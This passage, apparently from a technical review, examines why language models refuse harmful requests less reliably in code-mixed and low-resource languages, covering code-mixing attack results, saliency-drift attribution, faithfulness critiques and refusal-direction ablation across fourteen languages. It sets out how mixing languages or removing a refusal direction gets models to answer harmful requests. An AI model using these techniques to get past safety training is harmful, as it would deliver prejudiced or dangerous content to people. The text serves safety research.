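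The instruction is the easiest of the three to interpret because it leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. It also had the smallest effect on safe prompts (1.4 to 5.3 percentage points across the four models). Rephrasing changes much more than one word, and the attention method also acts directly on the output. Applying the same changes to a low-scoring word would show how much the choice of word matters.

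Still, the study makes it plausible that safety training tied refusal partly to English trigger words, which would be a simple explanation for the language gap. A model would then refuse too often when a harmless request contains such a word and too rarely when a harmful request lacks one. If so, replacing only the trigger words in a harmful request with words from another language should be enough to make the model answer it.

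### Harmful answers to code-mixed questions

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this prediction most directly in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026). They mixed English with Arabic, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, German, Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and tested three small open models from the Phi, Llama and Mistral families.

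Unlike the AdvBench requests used in much of this field, many of the printed examples are questions with a prejudiced premise, such as what damage immigrants do to the environment "specifically in Bengali culture". A completion is harmful if it accepts the premise. A safe answer may be a refusal, neutral or evasive, so the attack success rate here does not translate directly into a refusal rate.

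GPT-4o labelled each answer as harmful or not, taking into account the culture named in the question. Native speakers checked a sample of the code-mixed answers and disagreed with its labels on 16.7% of the Hindi ones and 20.0% of the Bengali ones.

There were two test sets. The generic set allows comparison between languages, while the local set contains questions tied to each culture. These are the average attack success rates over the ten languages:

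| Model | Generic set, English | Generic set, code-mixed | Local set, English | Local set, code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B) | 9.19% | 67.58% | 36.63% | 68.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.84% | 49.08% | 74.79% | 84.08% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.24% | 72.07% | 74.16% | 84.66% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the generic set than its table does. In the text, Phi rises from 9.46% to 69.08%, Mistral rises by 56.17 points, and Llama rises by 22.57. The table gives rises of 53.83 points for Mistral and 21.24 for Llama. These differences don't affect the conclusion.

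Each percentage behind the averages is based on few prompts. All 30 English percentages for the generic set are multiples of 1/74, which suggests 74 prompts per language. For example, Phi's 2.70% for questions about Bengali culture is 2 harmful answers out of 74. Only one of the 30 code-mixed percentages is a multiple of 1/74, so those percentages must come from a different number of prompts or some kind of averaging. With about 74 prompts, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is much smaller than Phi's 58-point rise but larger than Llama's rise for Spanish, from 21.62% to 27.25%.

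The local cells are even smaller. The lowest number of prompts consistent with all three models' English percentages is 70 for Arabic, 20 for Hindi and 11 for Russian.

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 9% to 69% alongside rates above 90% in Arabic and Hindi, but these figures come from different models and question sets. The 9% and 69% are Phi's averages on the generic set. The Arabic and Hindi rates, 91.12% and 93.14%, are Llama's on the local set, where it had already given harmful answers to 77.14% and 80.00% of the English questions. Most of the questions that drew harmful answers in Arabic and Hindi therefore also drew them in English.

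Banerjee and colleagues' generic results don't support a simple relationship between a language's distance from English and the size of the change, although the researchers suggest that more distant languages, such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese, had some of the largest changes. The largest rise was in German for Phi (76 points), in Russian for Llama (47 points) and in Portuguese for Mistral (69 points). Llama's rise in Arabic was under 10 points. These results are also evidence against the explanation that the models simply failed to understand the foreign words, since German and Portuguese are among the languages that small models tend to know best.

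Synthetic mixtures might contain combinations that no bilingual person would write, so the revised version also tests text from social media and reports that the effect holds there too. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. Seven models became worse at detecting safety risks when users mixed Roman Urdu with English or wrote entirely in it. The decline was smaller in instruction-tuned models and in reasoning models.

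### Saliency drift

To explain the failures, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the words of each English prompt and its code-mixed counterpart. They then turned the scores into ranks. For a word *w* in an English prompt *x*, the rank-inverse score is

RI(w; x) = 1 / rank of w in x

The most important word scores 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. Saliency drift is the difference between the word's score in English and the score of its counterpart *w′* in the mixed prompt *x′*:

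ΔRI(w) = RI(w; x) − RI(w′; x′)

A positive value means the word lost importance. If a word falls from first place to fourth, its drift is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Because the formula uses reciprocals, it gives most weight to changes near the top of the ranking. A fall from first to second gives a drift of 0.5, while a fall from fifth to twentieth gives only 0.15.

The paper's main example is a question about how immigrants harm historical sites by defacing them, asked in English and in a mixture of Hindi and English. Mistral gave a neutral, evasive answer to the English version but accepted the premise of the mixed one. The Hindi word *nuksan* ("harm" or "damage") scored 0.33, while its English counterpart scored 0.92. Scores for four of the words appear below, with ranks and drift calculated as if the prompt contained only those words.

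| Word | English score | Mixed score | English rank | Mixed rank | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuksan | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| immigrants | 0.87 | 0.41 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| deface | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3 | 4 | 0.08 |
| sites | 0.51 | 0.52 | 4 | 1 | −0.75 |

"Immigrants" lost more than half of its score but has no drift, because the scores of the words around it fell too. "Sites" has the largest drift, though its score hardly changed. A word's drift can therefore differ greatly from the change in its raw score. The raw scores are also relative, because Banerjee and colleagues rescaled them from 0 to 1 within each prompt. If one word's influence grows enough, the other words' rescaled scores can fall even though their influence hasn't changed.

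The example is also inconsistent. Banerjee and colleagues name "destruction", "immigrants" and "waste" as the high-scoring words in the English prompt, with scores of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.79. But the mixed question is about defacing historical sites and has no word for waste, and the table of scores gives 0.79 as the English score for "deface". The three English words do match another question in the paper, about immigrants, waste and the environment. It seems likely that the example compares two different questions, or that the discussion describes the wrong one. Either way, the fall from 0.92 to 0.33 is weak evidence about how mixing languages affects a given word's score.

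A Bengali example in the appendix is more useful. The English question asks about the destruction that immigrants cause with their waste, and the mixed version keeps "destruction", "immigrants" and "waste" in English. The scores for these three words still fell by 0.4 to 0.6. Because the words are the same in both versions, the fall must come from the words around them or from the answer being explained.

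### Three patterns of outcome

Banerjee and colleagues sorted the prompt pairs by whether each answer was safe or harmful. When the English prompt got a safe answer and the mixed prompt a harmful one, words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" dropped sharply in rank. When both answers were harmful, the toxic words kept their rank, and when both were safe, there was little drift of any kind. Pairs with a harmful answer to the English prompt and a safe answer to the mixed one were too rare to analyse.

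This pattern is what we would expect if a loss of influence caused the failures, and Banerjee and colleagues interpret it that way, but it is a correlation. They present it mainly through word clouds, in which larger words have lost more rank. To avoid negative sizes, they add the absolute value of the most negative drift to every drift value. In the four-word example they add 0.75, so "immigrants", which did not drift, would still appear in the cloud with a value of 0.75, about half the 1.42 given to *nuksan*, which drifted most. Reporting the average drift for each outcome, with a measure of its spread, would make the comparison much easier to judge.

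The pairs in which both answers were safe are a weak control if the printed example is typical. It asks about common concerns around tourism in Japan, a harmless question with no toxic words that could lose influence. A stronger control would use equally toxic questions that the model answered safely in both forms. Finding that toxic words kept their rank in those questions would support the link between drift and failure.

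In the pairs where both answers were harmful, the toxic words kept their influence, but the model still accepted the premise. The scores measure how much each word influenced the answer the model wrote, and any answer about parasites in slums will depend heavily on the word "parasites", whether it is a refusal or a slur. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model treated the word as a reason to refuse. Using the model's own answer as the target could also explain part of the main pattern, since the kind of answer changes in exactly those pairs where the drift is large.

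### Translating only some of the words

The paper's best evidence on what causes the failures comes from an experiment that changes the words directly. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much each word in the English questions contributed to toxicity by deleting it and recording how far an automatic toxicity rater's score fell. They then translated only the one to six most toxic words and had the model answer in mixed language.

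The attack succeeded less often with this edit than with full code-mixing. For Mistral on Bengali, the attack success rate was 64% with full code-mixing, 28% when only the most toxic word was translated, and 18% when the top two were. For Spanish, the rates were 76%, 51% and 39%. Translating further words made little difference. If models fail because toxic words lose their influence, the edit should have reproduced much of the failure, since it removes the English form of exactly those words.

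For the same model, the English rates were about 20% for questions about Bengali culture and 19% for questions about Spanish culture. Translating a question's two most toxic words into Bengali left it about as safe as the all-English version. With Spanish, the rate was still about twice the English level, so translating the toxic words reduced safety somewhat, though much less than full mixing did.

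Banerjee and colleagues then repeated the test with less toxic words (the 20th to 60th percentiles of the toxicity ranking). The attack success rate averaged 64 to 65% across the languages, compared with 72% for full mixing, and it stayed high whether they replaced one word or five. In these prompts the most toxic words stayed in English, where they should have been easiest for the model to recognise.

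These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's main explanation. They also count against the simple trigger-word account, in which a model should refuse as long as the English trigger is present. One of the paper's examples replaced only the word "fear" with its Bengali equivalent, *bhoy*, in a question that called a group of people parasites. Mistral appears to have misread *bhoy*, since it connected the word with gatherings for devotional songs, but it still wrote a hostile answer about "parasites".

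Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context of the toxic words matters more than the words themselves, and that a model fails to detect the harmful intent once that context is garbled. Saliency drift could be part of the same explanation, because foreign words in the context might weaken the influence of a nearby English toxic word, as the Bengali example in the appendix suggests. Drift would then be either a step through which the mixed context leads to the harmful answer or a side effect of whatever connects the two. Measuring drift in the partly translated prompts would be a good start. The combined explanation would be more credible if toxic words fell in the saliency ranking when neutral words were translated, but not when the toxic words themselves were.

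A simpler explanation is that translation made the toxic words milder. In another printed example, "psychopaths" and "avoid" were replaced, and the result contained *pagol*, which means "mad". The new question was less hostile and no longer grammatical. A judge could find the answer less harmful because the question was less harmful, even if the model was no better at recognising the danger. The choice of "avoid" as one of the two most toxic words also suggests that the ranking was noisy. Translating the edited questions back into English and rating their toxicity again would show how much milder they had become.

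The request for a mixed answer may also have affected the rate, because it changes the output as well as the prompt. It can't explain everything, since the Bengali prompts with two translated words included the same request and had a rate of 18%. But its effect could differ between languages, and an unaltered English question with a request for a mixed answer would be a useful baseline.

Ifebi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their code-mixed prompts also changed only the harmful words, yet the attack success rate reached 82% for Yoruba on Llama. The studies differ in their models, requests and scoring rules, but the difference in languages may matter most. Mistral can probably recognise common Spanish and Bengali insults, while Llama may recognise few of the Yoruba words for weapons or fraud. If so, translating a harmful word hides the harm only when the model can't recognise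 the translation, and some other mechanism operates in languages the model handles well. Running both sets of prompts on one model would test this.

Jamil and Rafi's study offers some indirect evidence that context matters. The failures they found were most pronounced for passive suicidal ideation, in which a person wishes to be dead without describing a plan. People often express this in ordinary words, so a model has to detect the risk from the whole sentence. However, the study measured behaviour without attributing it to particular words. Few researchers have used attribution to study refusal in more than one language, so the account of saliency drift depends heavily on one group's work.

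### Translation into English as a repair

If a model behaves more safely in English, an obvious remedy is to translate the prompt into English first. According to the revised paper's abstract, a "lightweight translation-based restoration strategy" recovers roughly 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing. If that figure applied to Phi's averages on the generic set, the attack success rate would fall from about 68% to 21%, compared with 9% in English.

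*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), a short overview by three of the same researchers, describes the repair somewhat differently, as detecting saliency drift and restoring the influence of the safety-critical words. The two descriptions are compatible if the method translates the words that have drifted, but translating selected words is a different experiment from translating a whole prompt.

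Translating the whole prompt into English changes the script, tokens, grammar and mixture of languages at once. A good translation keeps the request the same, so if the model then refuses, the form of the original prompt must have contributed to the earlier failure. The refusal also shows that the model can refuse that request in English, which is particularly useful to know for prompts whose harm might depend on local knowledge that the model lacks.

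The 80% recovery is compatible with all four explanations of the language gap, because an English prompt restores the conditions under which the model normally refuses. The result is therefore good evidence that the repair works, but almost no evidence that saliency drift in particular causes the gap.

A further test would be to translate the drifted words back into English and, separately, the same number of other words. If refusal returned only when the drifted words were translated, those words would have a special role. The earlier experiment gives reason to doubt this outcome. When Banerjee and colleagues translated the less toxic words and left the most toxic ones in English, Mistral still gave harmful answers about 64% of the time. Putting the toxic words back into English would leave a fully mixed prompt in much the same state, so a repair that worked well would probably have to translate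 some of the context too.

The drift formula is also hard to use in practice, because it compares a mixed prompt with its English counterpart. A deployed system that receives only the mixed prompt would have to translate it before calculating drift, and could then answer the translation instead, unless the purpose was to keep the user's wording and style. The system could look for toxic words with low scores in the mixed prompt alone, but it would then need another way to decide what counts as low.

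Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee warn in their overview that translation-based filters often miss risks in languages other than English and can misclassify content because of translation artefacts. Such errors are likely to be most common in low-resource languages and in informal mixed-language text with irregular spelling. A translation that softened an insult or dropped a threat would give the safety-trained model a harmless question to answer. A clumsy translation could also introduce one of the English trigger words that Yuan and colleagues studied and make the model refuse a reasonable request. A fair test of translation as a repair would therefore report refusals of harmless mixed-language prompts alongside the attack success rate.

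A more informative experiment would leave the mixed prompt unchanged and strengthen the toxic words' influence inside the model. If saliency drift causes the failures, this should restore refusal without translation, and strengthening neutral words by the same amount should have much less effect.

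## Whether attribution scores can be trusted across languages

The saliency-drift account assumes that attribution scores reflect what a model computes, and that they do so about equally well in English and in the other language. Critics have tested the first assumption since at least 2018, and the common methods have often done badly. A few studies have tested the second on tasks such as judging sentiment, but there seems to be no such test for refusal.

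### Randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that if scores explain what a model has learned, they should change when that learning disappears. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working backwards from the output, and compared the scores before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network to memorise them, and compared its scores with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

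Plain gradients changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same scores even when every weight was random. Once the top layers were random, the signed scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input no longer correlated with the originals, but their absolute sizes still did. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights.

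These image networks are now outdated, and the result was disputed even then. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the test images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

The difference between signed and absolute scores still matters for comparing languages. Zaman and Belinkov found the highest agreement between English and other languages when they used gradient times input and discarded the signs. Some of that agreement could come from the word embeddings alone, for example if common function words have short vectors in every language. Repeating the comparison with random weights above the embeddings would show how much of the agreement comes from the embeddings.

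A less drastic check, better suited to refusal, would be to compute the same scores on a version of the model from before safety training, which developers of open models often publish. If a word has the same score for refusal in both versions, that score doesn't reflect anything safety training added.

### A limit on complete methods

Passing a randomisation check shows only that the scores depend on the model in some way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a researcher can use the scores to predict how the model would behave if an input changed. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

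Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near the real input, such as whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model has the first. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. For any rule that uses only the scores, the theorem states that

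specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves equality, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

An example with one input shows why. Take f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1. But a small increase from x = 1 raises f and lowers g. The general proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours by keeping the models different near the input and changing them elsewhere until their scores match. This works for any class of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can.

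The theorem describes worst cases, and attribution might work better on a typical trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on real tabular data and images, though not language models. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at showing whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depended on the feature at all. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images.

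A researcher cannot increase a word slightly, but the same difficulty arises when replacing whole words. In the earlier toy cases, integrated gradients gave two words 0.5 each whether refusal required both words or just one. A model might refuse an English request if it recognises either of two words, but refuse the Yoruba version only if it recognises both. The scores could be identical in the two languages, even though losing one word would end the refusal only in Yoruba. A lack of drift is therefore weak evidence that refusal works the same way in both languages.

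Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. This takes little compute for a 20-word prompt, but the changed inputs introduce new problems.

### Deletion tests on language models

The standard tests of faithfulness delete tokens from the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes without the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency measures how little it changes when only those tokens remain. A sentence with a fifth of its words missing is unlike most text the model has seen, so the prediction may change because the input is broken. Zaman and Belinkov found that the two measures barely separated the attribution methods they tested. The scores had standard deviations across methods of 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the cross-language comparison.

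In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) added two controls and applied them to language models. First, they compared the top 20% of tokens with 50 random sets of the same size and reported how often the top tokens preserved the prediction better (the win rate). Second, they ran each test twice, once deleting the other tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other examples (retrieval infill). In their worked example, a model gives a film review a positive score of 0.78 and an empty review 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. With infill, the same two words preserve 39%.

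One study tested attention weights and a gradient method on seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. Under deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Nine of these were above 45%, close to chance, but one was 29.5%. The gradient method produced 14 of the 18, often because it gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

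The choice between deletion and infill can change which attribution method looks better. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights in Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill, while the gradient method stayed at about 83% under both. Deletion alone would therefore slightly favour attention weights, but infill makes them look worse than random. In 5 of 28 cases, switching procedures moved attention weights across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

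The random comparison also matters for larger models. In a separate test, Basu and Chakraborty scored sentences in the written reasoning of ten frontier models, and compared the usual comprehensiveness score with the win rate. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, the usual score looked good because removing almost anything made the output worse, even though the selected sentences did not clearly beat random ones.

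This evidence does not show how well integrated gradients, the method behind the saliency-drift results, works on current models. Basu and Chakraborty did not test it on models with 7 billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory. They describe its results on older encoder models as strong, but in their table for BERT, its significance rate is 0% on all five datasets.

Methods also disagree with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and found frequent conflicts, and 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their work. Disagreement alone doesn't show that any method is wrong, since occlusion and Shapley values, for example, measure different things. But a result from one method may not hold under another.

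### A test with a known answer

Another approach is to build prompts in which the important words are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing a password in a long irrelevant passage and asked the model to repeat the password. They then measured how much of the total score fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question, which should have received all of it.

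With 1,000 tokens of context, the best existing method put 21% of its total score on the relevant tokens on Llama-2-7B, and gradient times input put 12%. Giving every token the same score would have put 7.5% there. At 10,000 tokens, which Zhang and colleagues tested on two other models, no existing method exceeded 6%. Much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and on words such as "the" and "of". Their own method reached 39 to 45% at 1,000 tokens, so it still misplaced more than half of its score.

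These shares make the methods look worse than a ranking of tokens would, because small errors on each of 900 irrelevant tokens add up to a large total. If 7.5% of the tokens are relevant and receive 21% of the score, an average relevant token still scores about three times as high as an irrelevant one. Harmful requests are also much shorter, although Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the score was misplaced even in contexts of 100 tokens. Length could matter for the language gap, because a tokenizer that splits Yoruba heavily produces a longer prompt.

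### What can be said for attribution

Part of the poor record comes from badly chosen targets and baselines, and researchers can improve both. Using a fixed contrast between refusal and compliance as the target at least ensures that the scores concern the right decision. Infill and training with masked tokens make the inputs less unnatural. The impossibility theorem still applies after these changes, since it holds for any baseline outside the neighbourhood the researcher is asking about. If a benchmark provides harmless counterparts, they are still better baselines than zeros.

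A more modest defence is that scores too noisy to measure a word's influence may still suggest which words to test. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this. They deleted the half of each long document with the lowest scores and asked a 14-billion-parameter model questions about the rest. It answered 79.3% correctly when the deletions were based on gradient times input, compared with 45.5% for the naive baseline. Gradient times input did this well despite performing poorly on the password task.

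A shortlist should not depend on whether the highlighted words look right to people. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between a method's win rate and its agreement with the words human annotators marked. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely. This result weakens any argument that scores must be faithful because they highlight words such as "parasites".

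### Faithfulness in several languages

Zaman and Belinkov compare attribution scores across languages without using deletion. They assume that a faithful method should give similar scores when both the inputs and the outputs are similar, as with a sentence and its translation that get the same label. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlation between the English scores and those in the other language was 0.36 to 0.41 for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. This correlation with English tended to be higher for languages in which the models were more accurate on the task (a correlation of 0.83 across the seven languages).

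Word rankings shifted more in languages that the models know poorly, on a task unrelated to refusal. The methods may be less faithful in those languages, or the models may really rely on different words there. Researchers studying harmful Swahili prompts should therefore expect some saliency drift even if it plays no part in safety failures. The premise also does not hold for the cases of most interest, because a refusal and a harmful answer are not similar outputs.

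Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied whether using a multilingual model contributes to unfaithful attribution scores. They used five attribution methods to compare two multilingual models with single-language models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Scores on XLM-R, the larger multilingual model, were generally less faithful than scores on its single-language counterparts, while scores on the smaller one, mBERT, were mostly more faithful. The models are older classifiers, but the paper's analysis of word splitting is still useful.

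XLM-R's tokenizer splits words more often than the single-language tokenizers do. Zhao and Aletras report a correlation of −0.91 between the extra splitting and the change in comprehensiveness. This correlation rests on only six comparisons and mostly reflects the difference between the two model families, which also differ in size. They provide better evidence by giving XLM-R a French model's tokenizer. For integrated gradients, comprehensiveness was 1.07 times the random level with the original tokenizer and 1.44 times with the French one, compared with 1.67 times for the French model. Changing the tokenizer removed about 60% of the difference between XLM-R and the French model.

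Some of that difference may come from the test. Zhao and Aletras removed a fixed percentage of tokens, so a word split into three tokens counts as three removals. When they instead perturbed every token in proportion to its score, the difference between the multilingual and single-language models nearly disappeared.

Splitting can't explain everything, judging by Basu and Chakraborty's results on sentiment in six languages. GPT-2 had a win rate of 65% in Hindi, where its tokenizer produces about eight times as many tokens per character as in English, and 16% in French, where the ratio is under two. The French result needs replication, because another analysis in the paper gives 49% for what appears to be the same combination. The Llama-3.1-8B results are a clearer warning:

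| Language | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| French | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| Turkish | 73.0% | 70.3% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 44.8% |
| Chinese | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| Hindi | 44.6% | 35.1% |
| German | 39.1% | 35.1% |

These scores come from attention weights. Comparing French with Hindi would mean comparing useful scores with scores that did worse than random choice, so any difference between them could come from the method. The table doesn't rank the languages, though, because each language had its own set of reviews. When Basu and Chakraborty translated the same English reviews into French and German, GPT-2's win rate rose from 16% to 38% in French and fell from 52% to 34% in German.

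Asking the model which words it used does not avoid these problems. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked two models to label a text, copy out the words that supported the label and explain the decision. The text was in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and the explanation was either in that language or in English. The explanation language hardly affected accuracy, but it changed which words the models cited. For Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi sentence pairs, masking the cited words changed the label 72% of the time when the explanation was in Hindi and 46% when it was in English. On Bengali pairs, the words cited with English explanations matched human choices better than those cited with Bengali explanations. An English explanation can therefore look more convincing even when the words cited with it have less effect on the label.

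### How a safety comparison can produce false drift

Splitting a word into several tokens can by itself create drift. Suppose the three words of an English prompt score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first word ranks highest, so its rank-inverse score is 1. If the tokenizer splits that word's foreign counterpart into three pieces that score 0.2 each, the highest-scoring piece ranks second, behind the word at 0.3. The rank-inverse score falls to 1/2, although the word's total influence is still 0.6. In a code-mixed prompt, the foreign words are usually the ones that split, so ranking tokens would make them look less important and the English words look more important.

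Adding up the pieces before ranking removes this error. Splitting can also affect the target. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that small English models give a string significantly more probability when it is one token than when it is several. If a refusal's opening is one token in English but several in Yoruba, the contrast between refusal and compliance may shift for that reason alone. Choosing refusal and compliance openings with similar numbers of tokens would reduce the effect.

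Explaining whatever answer the model wrote can also create drift. *DePass* (2025), which introduces another attribution method, gives an everyday example in which the words in "The capital of France is" receive different scores when the target is "Paris" than when it is "known". For refusal, suppose that two words have the following effects in both English and Swahili.

| Word | Effect on refusal | Effect on compliance | Refusal minus compliance |
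|---|---|---|---|
| steal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| car | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Suppose also that the contrast in the last column starts at 0.5 for a blank English prompt and −0.5 for a blank Swahili one. Adding the two words gives 0.6 in English, so the model refuses, and −0.4 in Swahili, so it complies. A researcher who explains the actual answers will rank "steal" first in English and "car" first in Swahili, and will find a drift of 0.5 for "steal", even though each word has the same effects in both languages. With the fixed contrast, the drift is zero, and the whole gap between the languages is in the baseline values.

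Sorting prompt pairs by outcome can mislead even when the target is fixed. Suppose the contrast is 0 at the baseline in both languages, 3 on an English prompt that the model refuses and −1 on a translation that it answers. Completeness requires the word scores to sum to 3 in English and −1 in the translation, so their total falls by 4. Every pair in which refusal failed will show a fall of this kind, so the fall doesn't show that any particular word caused the failure. Comparing the words' ranks helps to show whether the harmful words lost more than the others.

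Even a fall in attribution scores concentrated on harmful words could be a side effect of a garbled context. If researchers measured drift first and used it to predict outcomes on new prompts, they would rule out a pattern found only by searching through known failures, but not a common cause of the drift and the failures.

### A protocol for comparing languages

A sound comparison would take most of its precautions before anyone looks at which prompts failed.

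1. Use one contrast between a refusal and a compliant opening as the target in both languages. Native speakers should supply several natural versions of each. Report the target's value at the baseline as well as on the prompt.

2. Use at least two methods that measure different things, such as integrated gradients and the removal of whole words. In each language, check that the top words beat random words under both deletion and infill. If a method fails in one of the languages, its scores there cannot support a comparison.

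3. Add up the scores within each word before ranking, and compare only words or phrases that correspond.

4. Repeat the analysis on a control pair of languages with no gap in refusal. The pair should resemble the test pair in how heavily the tokenizer splits the text and how well the model does on harmless tasks. English and German would be a poor control for English and Yoruba. If no suitable pair exists, have the model name the topic of the same prompts in the original two languages. Rankings that shift just as much there are not specific to refusal.

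5. Write down which words should matter and what should happen if their influence changes. Then test the prediction on new prompts, without selecting them by outcome.

For the last step, a researcher can restore a drifted word to English or strengthen its influence inside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a simple way to strengthen it, which is to raise the model's attention to chosen tokens. When a text contained conflicting passwords, this raised the probability of the model giving the second one from about 14% to 40%. In another test, they took 50 maths problems that a model had misread and picked out the overlooked words by hand. When they raised the model's attention to those words, it solved 45 of the problems.

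A researcher could test saliency drift by using the same technique to strengthen harmful words in one run and neutral words in another. Harmless prompts containing the same harmful words would show whether the change simply makes the model refuse everything. If strengthening neither kind of word restored refusal, the drift might be a side effect, or the problem might lie in how the model represents the words. More attention to a word passes on more of what its vector already contains, so it would do little for a word that the model never represented as harmful.

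## A shared refusal direction across languages

Raising a model's attention to a word changes its internal state, but researchers can also change that state without starting from a word. They can look for a pattern in the residual stream that accompanies refusal, remove or add it, and see whether the model behaves differently. If the same change has the same effect in English and Yoruba, refusal in both languages depends on something they share. Attribution scores cannot provide this kind of causal evidence, though the evidence covers only the part of the process that the researchers changed.

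### How researchers find the direction

The residual stream at one position is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. To find a direction in that space tied to refusal, researchers run the model on a set H of harmful prompts and a set N of harmless ones. They record the vector x at one layer and one position after the user's text, and subtract the averages:

r = (1/|H|) Σ_{t in H} x(t) − (1/|N|) Σ_{t in N} x(t)

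The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as their language and the chat system's markers. Researchers can then describe any state by its projection, a single number that measures how far the state lies along the direction r. Removing this direction sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, while adding it raises the projection.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in English in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. It is called the "refusal direction" because of this effect, but it may not represent refusal itself. Because r is calculated by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, it could represent a judgement that the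 request is dangerous, which later layers turn into a refusal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the method to 14 languages. Each layer and position yields a different candidate for r, and they kept the one whose removal lowered refusal most on a separate set of prompts. To compare so many candidates cheaply, they used a refusal score based on the first token of the answer:

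refusal score = log P(first token in R) − log P(first token not in R)

R is a list of tokens that typically open a refusal. If those tokens have a combined probability of 0.9, the score is 2.2. At 0.5 it is 0, and at 0.2 it is −1.4.

Each language needs its own list of refusal tokens, because German refusals, for example, tend to start with "Ich" and would look like compliance if scored against the English list. Wang and colleagues gave each model harmful and harmless requests in each language and kept the most frequent opening tokens that were distinctive of the answers to harmful ones. The lists also differ between models. For Yoruba, Qwen's list contains "Mo" and Gemma's contains "Mi" and "Emi", but Llama's contains only the English "I", which suggests that Llama tends to refuse Yoruba requests in English. A list is least reliable where the model seldom refuses, because there are few refusals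 to build it from.

### The experiment in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, PolyRefuse, by translating English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. For each language, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the refusal direction, 32 to choose among candidate directions and 572 harmful prompts to test the result. WildGuard classified the answers after translation back into English, so "compliance" again includes some confused answers.

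Before any intervention, compliance rates in seven of the languages were as follows:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Removing the English direction raised compliance in every language, across models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied with 57% of requests, the rate rose to 87%. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Removing any of these three brought compliance close to or above 90% in the languages that Wang and colleagues call "safety-aligned", meaning those in which the models had refused reliably.

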